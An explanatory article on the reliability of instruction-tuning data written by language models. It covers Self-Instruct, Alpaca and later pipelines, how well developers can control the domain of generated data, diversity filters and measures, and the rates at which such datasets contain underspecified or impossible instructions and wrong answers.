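# Reliability of instruction data written by language models: unspecified domains and inaccurate answers

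## How language models write their own instruction data

Instruction data are examples used to train a language model to do what a person asks. Each example holds an instruction ("sort this list"), sometimes an input (the list), and an answer (the sorted list). Researchers at first relied on people to write these examples, but since late 2022 they have increasingly let language models write them, including the answers. This is cheap and fast, but the developer has less control over the examples' topics, and a model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one.

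### Pretraining and instruction tuning

A chatbot starts as a pretrained model, which its developers train to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage, which also takes most of the computing power, according to *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026).

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, called predicting text and answering a request "very different." Fortune (2022) reported that when someone asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might return more phrases of the same kind instead of an explanation. That is a sensible prediction if requests tend to come in lists. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* starts from the observation that larger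 models are not inherently better at doing what users want.

The usual remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model further on instruction data so that it learns to imitate the answers. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, using answers written by human labelers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

Human-written examples are hard to get in large numbers. Writing them takes creativity to think up new tasks and expertise to solve them, as Wang, Kordi and colleagues argued in *SELF-INSTRUCT* (2022). One of the largest public collections, Super-NaturalInstructions, has 1,616 tasks. Building it took 88 contributors and several rounds of peer review, according to its first author in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025). Its tasks were mostly exercises from language-processing research, which are not what ordinary users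 ask for. Other public sets were similarly narrow or had only a few thousand examples. OpenAI had requests from real users but kept them private.

### The Self-Instruct pipeline

In December 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed having a language model write its own instruction data. They used GPT-3 as both the generator, which writes the examples, and the student, which trains on them.

This GPT-3 was a plain pretrained model that could barely follow instructions, but the method doesn't need it to. It relies on the model's tendency, as a next-word predictor, to continue a list of tasks when given one. The same tendency makes the model fail at the moon-landing request.

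The team and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks, 25 of them classification tasks, as examples to prompt the generator for new ones. For each prompt, the program draws eight instructions from a pool. Six are human-written, and two are ones GPT-3 produced in earlier rounds, included for variety. The program prints them as a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and leaves number nine blank. GPT-3 fills in number nine and continues the list, stopping when it reaches number sixteen, if not before. Instructions that pass a filter join the pool and can appear in later prompts.

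Next, GPT-3 is asked whether the new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers, such as "spam" and "not spam". Its prompt includes 12 instructions that are classification tasks and 19 that are not, each correctly labeled, as examples.

GPT-3 writes the rest of the example in an order that depends on whether the task was labeled as classification. For other tasks, it works input-first. If the instruction is to sort a list, GPT-3 makes up a list and then sorts it, guided by worked examples from different tasks. This order produced lopsided data for classification. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 usually made up sentences that had none. For classification, it therefore works output-first. It writes down the possible labels and then composes an input to suit each one, so the example is correct only if the input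 fits its label.

Wang and colleagues also describe the format in symbols. An instruction *I* defines a task *t*, which has one or more instances, each a pair of an input *X* and an output *Y*. The trained model *M* should satisfy *M*(*I*, *X*) = *Y*. The input may be empty, as with the instruction "write an essay about school safety". GPT-3 writes *Y*, and the definition does not require *Y* to be true.

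The last step is the filter, which consists of fixed rules:

- A new instruction enters the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction is below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Instructions with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph" drop out, because a text model usually cannot handle them.
- So do instructions that are too long or too short, and answers that merely repeat the input.
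- Among instances of the same instruction, the program removes exact duplicates, as well as instances that share an input but give different outputs.

Nearly all of these rules concern form. The rule about conflicting outputs comes closest to checking an answer, but it works only when GPT-3's outputs contradict each other, so a false answer that appears once in a normal format passes.

The run produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, 35,878 of which had no input. The answers were short, averaging 18.9 words. Generating the whole set cost about $600.

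### Why flawed data was worth using

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on this data for two passes, at a further cost of $338, and tested it on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions that it had not trained on. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. The training raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early InstructGPT model, trained with private user data and human annotation, scored 40.8. GPT-3 trained on an existing public dataset built with extensive human labelling scored 37.9.

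Some of the 33-point gain in ROUGE-L must come from the model learning to answer briefly and then stop, which false answers can teach about as well as true ones. ROUGE-L in its usual form balances two fractions: the share of the reference that appears in the answer, and the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is "yes" and the model writes "yes" followed by 49 words of rambling, the first fraction is 1 and the second is 1/50, so the combined score is about 4 out of 100 even though the model got the answer right. GPT-3 behaved much like this before instruction tuning. It usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have.

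That helps explain how the method could work even though only 54% of the examples in a sample the team checked were valid in every part. Wang and colleagues similarly noted that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly right.

Human judges also saw an improvement, so the gain is not just a quirk of the metric. The team wrote 252 new instructions closer to everyday use, on topics such as email and social media, and graded the models' responses on a four-level scale. When responses with minor flaws counted as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within 5% of the early InstructGPT model. Adding more data of the same kind helped little after about 16,000 instructions. But when the team kept the instructions and inputs and had a newer InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, rewrite every answer, the model trained on the new answers did 10% better.

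### Alpaca and later practice

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford built on that approach in *Alpaca* (2023). They started from the same 175 seed tasks but simplified the pipeline and used text-davinci-003 to write both the instructions and the answers. This produced 52,000 instructions for under $500. They then trained a different, much smaller model on the data, Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, which took three hours and less than $100 of rented computing. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca's answers won 90 times against text-davinci-003's and lost 89 times.

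That result made the recipe look like a bargain, and it was for style, but not for factual accuracy. Taori and colleagues listed made-up statements as a common failure, even compared with text-davinci-003, and gave the example of Alpaca naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974. A near-tie in a small preference test among the authors does not rule out a gap in accuracy, and they conceded that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

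Model-written training data is now routine. *Autodata* (2026) describes it as "a central ingredient" in the training that follows pretraining. Developers now often take the instruction from a real source and have a model other than the student write the answer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a large open model, took chat prompts from public conversation datasets, sampled several answers from another developer's model, GLM-5, and kept the one that a scoring model rated best. For graphics-chip code, it discarded any candidate that failed to compile or gave wrong results. Patel and colleagues turned real user queries into about 18 million templates and filled them from existing documents, producing over a billion pairs. *It's All Training* (2026) drops the separate instruction-tuning stage and trains models from scratch on synthetic text derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Some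 models still write their own training data. In the version that *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) studies, the model samples many candidate answers per question and filters them with a verifier. According to *Know What You Don't Know* (2026), most methods still generate data, filter it and then train on it.

### The Self-QA complaint

The best-known methods of early 2023 had none of these safeguards. That May, Zhang and Yang (2023), two researchers at the Beijing financial technology company Du Xiaoman Financial, criticized Self-Instruct and two related methods, Self-Align and Self-Chat, in *SELF-QA*. They wrote that the methods' instructions "cannot specify domains and content" and that the methods could not ensure "the accuracy and professionalism of the instruction responses". In their alternative, the model writes questions and answers from a supplied text.

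Zhang and Yang stated this as fact and did not measure how often either failure occurs. Their comparison table reduces this to two columns, "domain customization" and "correctness guarantee", and gives all three older methods a cross in both. The cross for Self-Align under "domain customization" is a little harsh, since by their own description Self-Align uses topics to guide part of its generation.

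The wording also combines four separate problems: domain, completeness, correctness and professional quality. "Cannot specify domains" most naturally means that the developer cannot choose the subject, and the paper's introduction supports that reading by describing limited control over domain coverage. But an instruction can also be unspecific because it leaves out something the reader needs to answer it. "Accuracy and professionalism" covers both whether an answer is true and whether it is good enough for a professional.

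Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants an assistant for its staff, and a language model writes the training examples. Each of these invented examples has only one fault.

| Fails on | Instruction | Answer | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Write a one-line birthday message for a colleague who gardens. | Happy birthday, and may the slugs stay away all year. | It has nothing to do with pharmacy. |
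| Completeness | Can the patient take the two medicines on this prescription together? | Please give the names and doses of both medicines. | There is no prescription, so nobody could answer the question. |
| Correctness | Which drug treats paracetamol poisoning? | Acute cases need naloxone, as early as possible. | Naloxone reverses opioids. The treatment is acetylcysteine. |
| Professional quality | How does an adult take paracetamol for a headache? | Swallow the tablets with water. | This is true, but it omits the daily limit and the warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. |

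The birthday message is a good training example for someone with different needs. Domain vagueness, the lack of control over which subjects the generator covers, is a fault of the whole collection and can't be seen in a single example. In the prescription example, the fault is in the question itself. It is an underspecified instruction, and the right response is to ask for the missing details.

Correctness and professional quality both concern the answer. A false answer fails both standards, but an answer with no false statements can still fail the professional one. A pharmacist would reject the naloxone answer only because it is false. The headache answer contains no false statements, so a check for truth alone would let it through. Anyone can spot a missing prescription, and a reference book is enough to catch the naloxone mistake, but only someone who knows the work would notice what the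 headache advice leaves out.

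## Instructions with no assigned domain

If the hospital pharmacy runs Self-Instruct exactly as Wang and colleagues published it, the pharmacy will get tens of thousands of instructions but have no way to specify how many should concern medicines. This domain vagueness applies to the content within a subject as well as to the choice of subject.

Domain vagueness is different from low diversity, though the two are easy to confuse. A diverse collection can cover cookery, tax law, poetry and geometry but contain nothing on cardiology, while a heart clinic may want a narrow collection of ten thousand cardiology questions. Domain vagueness also doesn't make individual instructions underspecified. For example, "How do beta blockers affect the heart rate?" is a complete question even in a collection meant for accountants.

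Suppose the developer wants a share *q*ₖ of the examples to fall in subject *k*, and the generator produces a share *p*ₖ. Diversity depends only on the produced shares. Entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, is a common measure of it and is highest when the examples are spread evenly over the subjects. Domain control instead depends on how close the produced shares are to the wanted ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *q*ₖ log(*q*ₖ/*p*ₖ), is zero when the two match and grows as wanted subjects run short.

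A collection spread evenly over ten subjects has an entropy of log 10, the maximum for ten subjects. But if none of them is cardiology and the developer wanted half the examples to be on cardiology, the divergence between the wanted and delivered shares is infinite, because the formula divides a half by zero. Self-Instruct doesn't let the developer specify the wanted shares, so nothing in it moves the delivered shares closer to them.

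### What models write about when nobody names a subject

When the prompt doesn't specify a subject, the generator writes more often about subjects that are common in its training text than about rare ones. The seed tasks also bias the output towards their own subjects, because they make up most of the examples in every prompt.

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this, though they did not present it as a finding. Under the heading "Tail phenomena", they wrote that they would not be surprised if most of the method's gains were on tasks that appear often in the pretraining text. The trained model might then be brittle on uncommon and creative instructions.

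Wang and colleagues did measure what kinds of task GPT-3 had written. They used a parser to extract each instruction's main verb and its direct object, such as "write" and "essay". About half of the instructions had this structure. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of the whole set, or about 28% of the instructions with a verb and an object. They took this as a sign of diversity, which seems fair for kinds of task. But a verb and its object give little information about the topic. "Write an essay" could be about asthma or inflation, so the analysis cannot show whether the set contains any cardiology.

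More direct evidence comes from Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They gave 16 open models short openings with no subject in them, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." or bare punctuation. The models wrote 256,000 continuations, and another model labelled the subject of each. The output covered a lot of ground, with 123 subjects that had at least 50 samples. But each family of models had its favourites:

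- OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%.
- Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%).
- DeepSeek's models produced religious text in 4.6% of samples, against less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.
- Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

The models also differed within a subject. For programming, the Llama and Qwen models mostly used Python, and the DeepSeek models mostly used Fortran. The mix of subjects in instructions generated without an assigned domain therefore depends partly on whose model the developer used.

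These percentages do not apply directly to a Self-Instruct run, because the seed tasks would change the mix. Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the standard markers that identify a user's message, because with it the models often just generated a question about what the user wanted.

Their result on law matters more for domain control. GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of samples, the lowest rate of the four families, but it does not necessarily do worse than the others on tests of law. How often a model writes about a subject unprompted is a poor guide to how well it performs on that subject, so a developer who wants legal examples may only need to ask for them.

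Alpaca replaced Self-Instruct's pretrained generator with an instruction-tuned one, which may have narrowed the subjects further. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version on eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food...", using 50 completions of each prompt. The instruction-tuned version produced fewer distinct topics for every prompt. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tendency in essays. Twenty models each wrote 20 essays on any subject they chose. The form of the essays varied from model to model, but the models tended towards the same abstract keywords.

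### How repetitive the output is

A generator given the same request thousands of times may also repeat itself. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended user queries to 25 models and collected 50 answers per query from each model. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the pairs of model and query, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

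Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a self-help page. This suggests that mixing several generators is unlikely to eliminate repetition on its own.

A similarity of 0.8 looks high next to answers to unrelated queries, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this comparison only gives a sense of the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the same team's data to build a stricter comparison from pairs of answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often.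 The repetition is therefore real but smaller than the original comparison suggests.

It can still be severe on a single request. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. Time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and neither team measured how often people would choose it.

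Both teams repeated one fixed query, whereas Self-Instruct changes the examples in its prompt every time. Changing the examples should reduce the repetition, but these experiments do not measure by how much.

### Why the overlap filter does not control the subject

Self-Instruct prevents repetition mainly by limiting word overlap, measured with ROUGE-L, to 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual score is the harmonic mean of *L*/*m* and *L*/*n*, which simplifies to 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

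Nothing in the formula depends on what the words mean. Three invented pairs show the effect:

| Instruction already in the pool | New instruction | *L* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short summary of the causes of asthma | Write a short summary of the causes of inflation | 8 | 16/18 = 0.89 | Rejected |
| What is the usual adult dose of ibuprofen? | What is the usual adult dose of amoxicillin? | 7 | 14/16 = 0.88 | Rejected |
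| List five tips for staying healthy | What are good habits for staying well? | 2 | 4/13 = 0.31 | Kept |

The requests about asthma and inflation are unrelated, but they share eight of their nine words, so only the first is kept. Both requests for health tips are kept, even though they ask for nearly the same thing.

The ibuprofen pair would cause the pharmacy the most difficulty. Its staff need the same few questions answered for hundreds of medicines, but the filter lets through only one version of each question unless the generator keeps rewording it. A rule that encourages variety across a general collection can therefore make coverage of a single domain less thorough.

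The rule also wastes much of what the model generates. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *SeDi-Instruct*, found that Self-Instruct had to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, so it discarded about 58%. The proportion rises as the pool grows, since each new instruction must differ from more existing ones. They estimate that the 0.7 cut-off alone removes about half of the generated instructions, while a cut-off of 0.85 would remove about 20%.

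Kim and colleagues adopted the looser cut-off and dealt with the extra repetition during training. They clustered similar instructions and drew one from each cluster for every batch, the small group of examples that a model processes at once. They needed 36% fewer calls to the generator to reach 10,000 kept instructions.

The student model averaged 46.9 over four benchmarks, against 46.1 with ordinary Self-Instruct data. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 5.2% gain in accuracy, which matches the average of the four relative gains. Most of that 5.2% comes from one chat test, where the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. The researchers also replaced weak seed tasks during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cut-off. Still, it gives no sign that the stricter rule was worth its drawbacks. Even the looser rule would reject the request about inflation,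 which scores 0.89 against the one about asthma.

### Measuring diversity

In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 measures of dataset diversity. They drew 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each from a pool of three public chat collections, using selection methods that favour different kinds of variety. They then trained a Llama 3 model on each dataset and checked whether the datasets that scored as more diverse produced better models.

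Measures of vocabulary did badly. For example, the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, hardly differed between the good datasets and the bad ones. Measures that add up the distances between embeddings overrated collections of outliers. Measures of how well a dataset covers the pool underrated datasets whose examples lay far apart.

Yang and colleagues' own measure, NovelSum, combines the two ideas. The novelty of an example *xᵢ* is a sum over all the other examples *xⱼ*:

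Σⱼ (1/*r*ᵢⱼ)^α · σ(*xⱼ*)^β · *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

*d* is the distance between the two embeddings, and *r* is 1 for the nearest neighbour, 2 for the next and so on, so close neighbours count most. The factor σ is large where the pool is crowded, as it is for mathematics and code, because a model can learn different things from two examples there that look alike. The exponents α and β set how much each adjustment matters. The dataset's score is the sum of the novelty of its examples, and it had a correlation of 0.97 with the trained model's performance.

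NovelSum may well suit building a general chat model, which is what Yang and colleagues' two benchmarks test, but it does not measure domain control. Like the other measures, it is computed only from the dataset and its source pool. If the pool has no cardiology, a dataset can cover the pool perfectly, and its score will not be lower for leaving cardiology out.

In *From Tags to Trees*, Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that lets the developer set a target share of the data for each concept. They trained a model to label each example with the specific concepts it involves, then grouped the labels into a tree with broad subjects at the top and single concepts at the bottom. A broad label such as "Math" cannot distinguish matrix decomposition from linear equations. The program picks examples one at a time, rewarding quality and variety and penalizing Kullback–Leibler divergence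 from the target shares. Matching the target raised performance in the chosen domains by an average of 4.24% over the same method without it.

But this method selects from existing examples. If nobody has written any cardiology questions, the developer has to generate them.

### Naming the subject before generation

The simplest way to direct a generator toward a domain is to change the seed tasks. If all the examples in the prompt concern cardiology, most of the instructions it generates will too. Developers were doing this for programming by 2023, so Zhang and Yang's statement that Self-Instruct cannot specify domains is fair for the published method but too strong for the approach in general. But someone who knows the field has to write the seeds, and the generator tends to stay close to them.

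In *Explore-Instruct*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to produce instructions that differed more from the seeds by first having the model divide the domain into tasks. Their program starts with one broad task, such as solving mathematics problems, and asks GPT-3.5 to split it into smaller tasks, down to two levels. It also returns to each parent task to ask for alternatives that the earlier splits missed. GPT-3.5 then writes 500 instructions with answers for each task.

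Wan and colleagues tested whether the map helped by comparing samples of 10,000 examples. In mathematics, their instructions contained 917 distinct verb–noun pairs, compared with 451 for Self-Instruct with mathematical seeds. The difference was smaller in rewriting (2,015 against 1,715) and very small in brainstorming (790 against 781).

Here, a "domain" is a type of task, such as rewriting or brainstorming. Mathematics is the only domain that is also a subject. A thorough map of rewriting tasks would give the generator operations such as shortening, simplifying and correcting texts, but not subjects for those texts, such as the heart.

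In *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead built their map, GLAN, from school and university subjects. GPT-4 proposed a list of fields and disciplines, and human annotators voted on which to keep, leaving 126 disciplines. GPT-4 then listed 100 to 200 subjects for each discipline and wrote a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session.

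The program picks one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts, then asks for a homework problem that uses them. A single session with five concepts allows 31 combinations, and a pair of such sessions allows several hundred more. The full run produced 10 million questions with answers. A developer who needs a missing field can add it to the list and generate questions for that field alone.

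For the pharmacy, this is close to what Self-Instruct lacked. However, the wide coverage of the GLAN data did not by itself give the student model much wider knowledge. Training on the data raised the student, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, from 43.4% to 80.8% on a test of grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 62.9% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

A developer can also bring in a domain by describing a persona, such as a nurse on a cardiac ward, and asking the generator for a task that this person would want done. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a simple version by telling their 15 models "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery" before asking for metaphors. One measure of the embeddings' spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But when a language model sorted the answers by central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change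 that could be due to chance.

The most common idea's share of the answers that the model could classify did fall, from 48% to about 35%. So the persona clearly changed how the answers were written, but its effect on how many ideas they contained is less clear. A single poet is also a weak test of domain control, since a proper test would need many personas from different lines of work.

### DS²-Instruct from start to finish

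*DS²-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, March 2026) starts from a list of keywords and needs no seed tasks. The developer supplies only a description of the task. For finance, the task is to answer multiple-choice questions from the chartered financial analyst exam, and the description lists the exam's topics, such as asset valuation and professional ethics. The generator is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model.

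**Collecting keywords.** The generator first lists 50 core keywords for the task, then expands the list over 100 rounds. In each round, it receives a few keywords chosen at random from the list so far and names five concepts that a learner would need first and five more advanced ones that build on them. This can add as many as 1,000 keywords.

The program then looks for terms the generator missed. It combines some of the keywords with the task description and searches documents from Wikipedia, GitHub, the question site Stack Exchange, the preprint server arXiv and the legal archive FreeLaw. It passes the five best matches to the generator, which extracts any new keywords.

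Each keyword goes into a prompt for writing instructions, along with a level of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify exam questions. The six levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. In the set for logical reasoning, a remembering question asks for the definition of satisfiability. An applying question gives two statements about a secure computer system and asks what follows from them. A creating question asks for a new puzzle in which two events always occur together but it is unclear whether one causes the other.

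The program also pairs keywords to get questions about how two concepts relate. For pairs, it uses only the four levels from understanding to evaluating, so a pair can produce four instructions, while a single keyword can produce six.

The program checks answers by having the generator answer each instruction five times, with some randomness, and comparing the final answers. If at least three agree, it keeps the instruction with the majority answer. Otherwise, it drops the instruction as unclear or too uncertain.

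Xu and colleagues' reasoning that a model is unlikely to keep making the same mistake holds for slips but not for misconceptions. If the generator gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, independently on each try, that answer gets at least three of the five votes about 68% of the time. The check also needs a final answer short enough to compare, such as a letter or a number. All seven of Xu and colleagues' tests have one, but a pharmacist's explanation to a patient has no such answer.

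The resulting instructions were far more varied in wording than Self-Instruct's. For the finance exam, the method produced 5,706 distinct verb–noun pairs, compared with 505 for a version of Self-Instruct with finance seeds. The two sets had a similar total number of pairs, so size does not explain the gap.

One of the authors also checked a random sample of 500 examples:

| | Grade-school mathematics | Medical licensing exam |
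|---|---|---|
| Valid instruction | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| Valid answer | 91.3% | 94.9% |
| Fits the domain | 94.9% | 90.9% |

Most of the examples written for the medical domain were suitable medical examples. Self-Instruct has no step that would have ensured this. About one in eleven still fell outside the domain, even though every prompt described it.

**The effect on students.** Xu and colleagues trained three smaller models on 6,000 examples per test. The scores are percentages, before and after training:

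| Test | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA (finance) | 53.7 → 58.3 | 9.8 → 56.9 | 4.6 → 55.7 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 60.3 → 63.6 | 24.9 → 48.6 | 14.9 → 39.1 |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 48.4 → 51.0 | 27.4 → 39.2 | 14.0 → 43.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 26.3 → 26.4 | 12.5 → 30.4 | 8.6 → 30.2 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 32.8 → 44.3 | 9.8 → 35.3 | 9.5 → 32.2 |
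| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 71.5 → 78.9 | 12.6 → 58.3 | 14.8 → 42.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.4 → 60.1 | 3.5 → 23.2 | 1.4 → 21.8 |

Part of the large gains for Llama and Mistral probably comes from learning the answer format. The first five tests offer a fixed set of options, so guessing would score at least 25%. Before training, Mistral scored under 15% on all five, and Llama scored under 13% on three. A model that does worse than guessing is most likely not answering in the required format, which for most of these tests is one line with a reason and one with a letter. DS²-Instruct includes the test's format in its task description, so its examples teach that format.

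The same problem affects the comparison with other methods. Llama trained on data from InstructMix, a rival method, still scored only 15.9% on the logic test.

The Qwen2.5 results show more clearly what the domain data added, because the model could already answer in the required form. It gained about six points on average, less than two points more than with the next best method. Its largest gains were in logic and competition mathematics. It gained 2.6 points on the medical licensing exam, and its graduate science score stayed close to chance. The data seems to have given the model practice at working through problems more than new knowledge of a field.

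When Xu and colleagues left out the keyword expansion, the document search, the levels of thinking or the agreement check, Mistral's scores fell.

### What naming the domain leaves unsolved

Naming a domain largely solves the problem of coverage but does little for correctness, because it gives the generator no new knowledge. GLAN is the clearest example. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to list the subjects because they thought GPT-3.5 might not handle the rarer ones well. They then used GPT-3.5, the weaker but faster model, to write the training answers, including those on the rarer subjects.

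DS²-Instruct includes a check, but an author who reviewed examples still found invalid answers in about 5% of the medical ones and 9% of the mathematical ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the generator's knowledge can carry over into the data.

They also concede that their keywords may favour well-documented topics over new or niche ones. The keywords come from the generator's memory and a fixed collection of documents, and both contain more about common subjects. None of the five document sources specialises in medicine, although two of the seven tests are medical. So although keyword expansion removes the imbalance between cardiology and other fields, it can produce a similar one within cardiology, with many questions on heart attacks and few on rare inherited disorders.

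A developer can correct this by adding the rare disorders to the list by hand, but that makes wrong answers more likely. An undirected generator mostly writes about subjects that are common in its training text, where its answers are most likely to be right. As a developer directs it more precisely towards rare subjects, more of its answers come from the areas that text covers least. Zhang and Yang addressed this by taking the subject from a document and giving the generator that document to answer from.

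## Instructions that leave out what is needed to answer

An instruction can be on the right subject and still leave out information needed to answer it. For example, a pharmacy's question about two medicines on a prescription is underspecified if the prescription isn't included.

An open-ended instruction can have many good answers without leaving out anything needed to answer it. Someone who asks for a birthday message for a colleague who gardens would be happy with either of two good messages, even if they are worded very differently.

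An impossible instruction requires material that the model cannot read, such as a photograph or a web page. Which instructions are impossible depends partly on the system. A chatbot with a browser can open a web address, but text-davinci-003, which wrote the Alpaca data, could only work with the text in its prompt.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) also distinguishes underspecified requests from ambiguous ones. "How do I dilute MS?" is ambiguous because "MS" can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and a careful reader can see both meanings in the request. An underspecified request omits a needed fact, and nothing in its wording reveals the omission, so a model can assume a value without saying so and answer confidently.

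### Three examples from Alpaca

Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, found these items while labelling errors in the Alpaca data:

| Instruction | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write a tweet summarizing this article about an animal rescue in Thailand. | "The article" | A tweet announcing that a rescue has freed 63 bears from trafficking |
| Sort the following 10 fruits into three categories. | A list of ten fruits | Three numbered groups with no names |
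| Summarize the New York Times article about the rise of AI. | A web address | A summary of an article titled "The Rise of Artificial Intelligence" |

The tweet instruction is clearly underspecified. Its input contains two words instead of the article, and text-davinci-003 made up the bears.

The fruit-grouping instruction is harder to classify. Weber-Genzel and colleagues called it underspecified because it does not name the categories, but it could just as well be called open-ended, since most people would accept any sensible grouping. The answer is poor either way, because it groups plums and cherries with bananas, and peaches with watermelons, without explanation. If text-davinci-003 had grouped the fruits by size and labelled the groups, few people would have called the example faulty.

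A model without a browser could not summarize the newspaper article and could only guess at its content from the address. A similar item gives the address of Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence, and the answer is a general definition of AI. The model could write this definition from memory, and it may be close to what the page says. An impossible instruction can therefore get a passable answer, which makes the fault easy to overlook.

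Some items could be classed either as underspecified or as needing an image, a table or a tool. One describes a dataset of 500 people's incomes without giving any of the values, and the answer puts the mean at $50,000. Weber-Genzel and colleagues grouped it with items that need images or web pages because it needs a table, but the user could have typed in the numbers. Of 146 Alpaca items that they agreed were faulty, 13 were underspecified and 29 needed an image, a table or a tool. They did not choose these items at random, so the counts can't be used to estimate rates for Alpaca as a whole.

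### How the pipeline produces them

Because GPT-3 writes the instruction first in Self-Instruct, it can write "summarize this article" even though no article exists.

When an instruction leaves out its input, the next step has to supply it. That is easy for a short list of numbers, but an article takes several hundred words, and a short stand-in such as "The article" can fill the space instead. GPT-3 then writes an answer because every worked example in its prompt has one, and the pipeline gives it no way to return the instruction as incomplete. The result passes the filter because its length and format are normal.

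Alpaca's generator wrote whole examples at once, but each still began with the instruction. The generator sometimes filled in the input field when it should have left it empty. For example, one item with an instruction to write an essay on public transport has "No input required." as its input.

Word filters catch only some of the impossible instructions. One Alpaca item is a question about how to use "this photo" in a marketing campaign, and its input is a tag for an image in an email. A filter for "image" or "picture" in the instruction would miss it.

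Required fields cause the same problem in tool-use data, which teach a model to call outside programs such as a weather service. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for the weather in "a specific location" that doesn't name the location. The program requires an address, so the generated call contains "San Francisco".

### How common missing details are in tool-use data

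Iskander and colleagues examined two collections that ChatGPT had helped to write, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. They judged the instructions on three criteria:

- Specificity: the instruction contains every detail the model needs. A request for the films of "a famous actor" fails.
- Coherence: the requests belong together and come in a sensible order. A request for films for a family movie night fails if it goes on to ask for the latest version of C++.
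- Solvability: the available tools can do what the user wants.

The researchers first annotated the same 20 ToolBench examples. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability. They then labelled 50 examples from each collection and used these to test ChatGPT as an automatic checker.

When asked directly whether a ToolBench instruction was specific enough, ChatGPT agreed with the human label 54% of the time and found only 36% of the vague instructions. It did better when it first listed the details the request called for, then looked for each one in the instruction and marked any that were missing. Agreement rose to 74%, and it found 84% of the vague instructions. A missing detail seems to be much easier to notice once the checker has written down what the answer requires.

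They ran the automatic checks on both training sets in full:

| Share of instructions flagged | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Not specific | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Not coherent | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Not solvable | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| At least one of these | 47.3% | 27.2% |

The checker also flagged some instructions that the human annotators had accepted. Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives about 17% vague instructions in ToolBench and 15% in ToolAlpaca, but the samples of 50 make these estimates rough.

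Iskander and colleagues then trained a small LLaMA model on 10,000 ToolBench examples. It handled 35% of the test requests when the examples were chosen at random and 49% when they had all passed the three instruction checks, which is at least as good as the 45% it reached with 73,000 unfiltered examples. On ToolAlpaca, the differences were within the margin of error.

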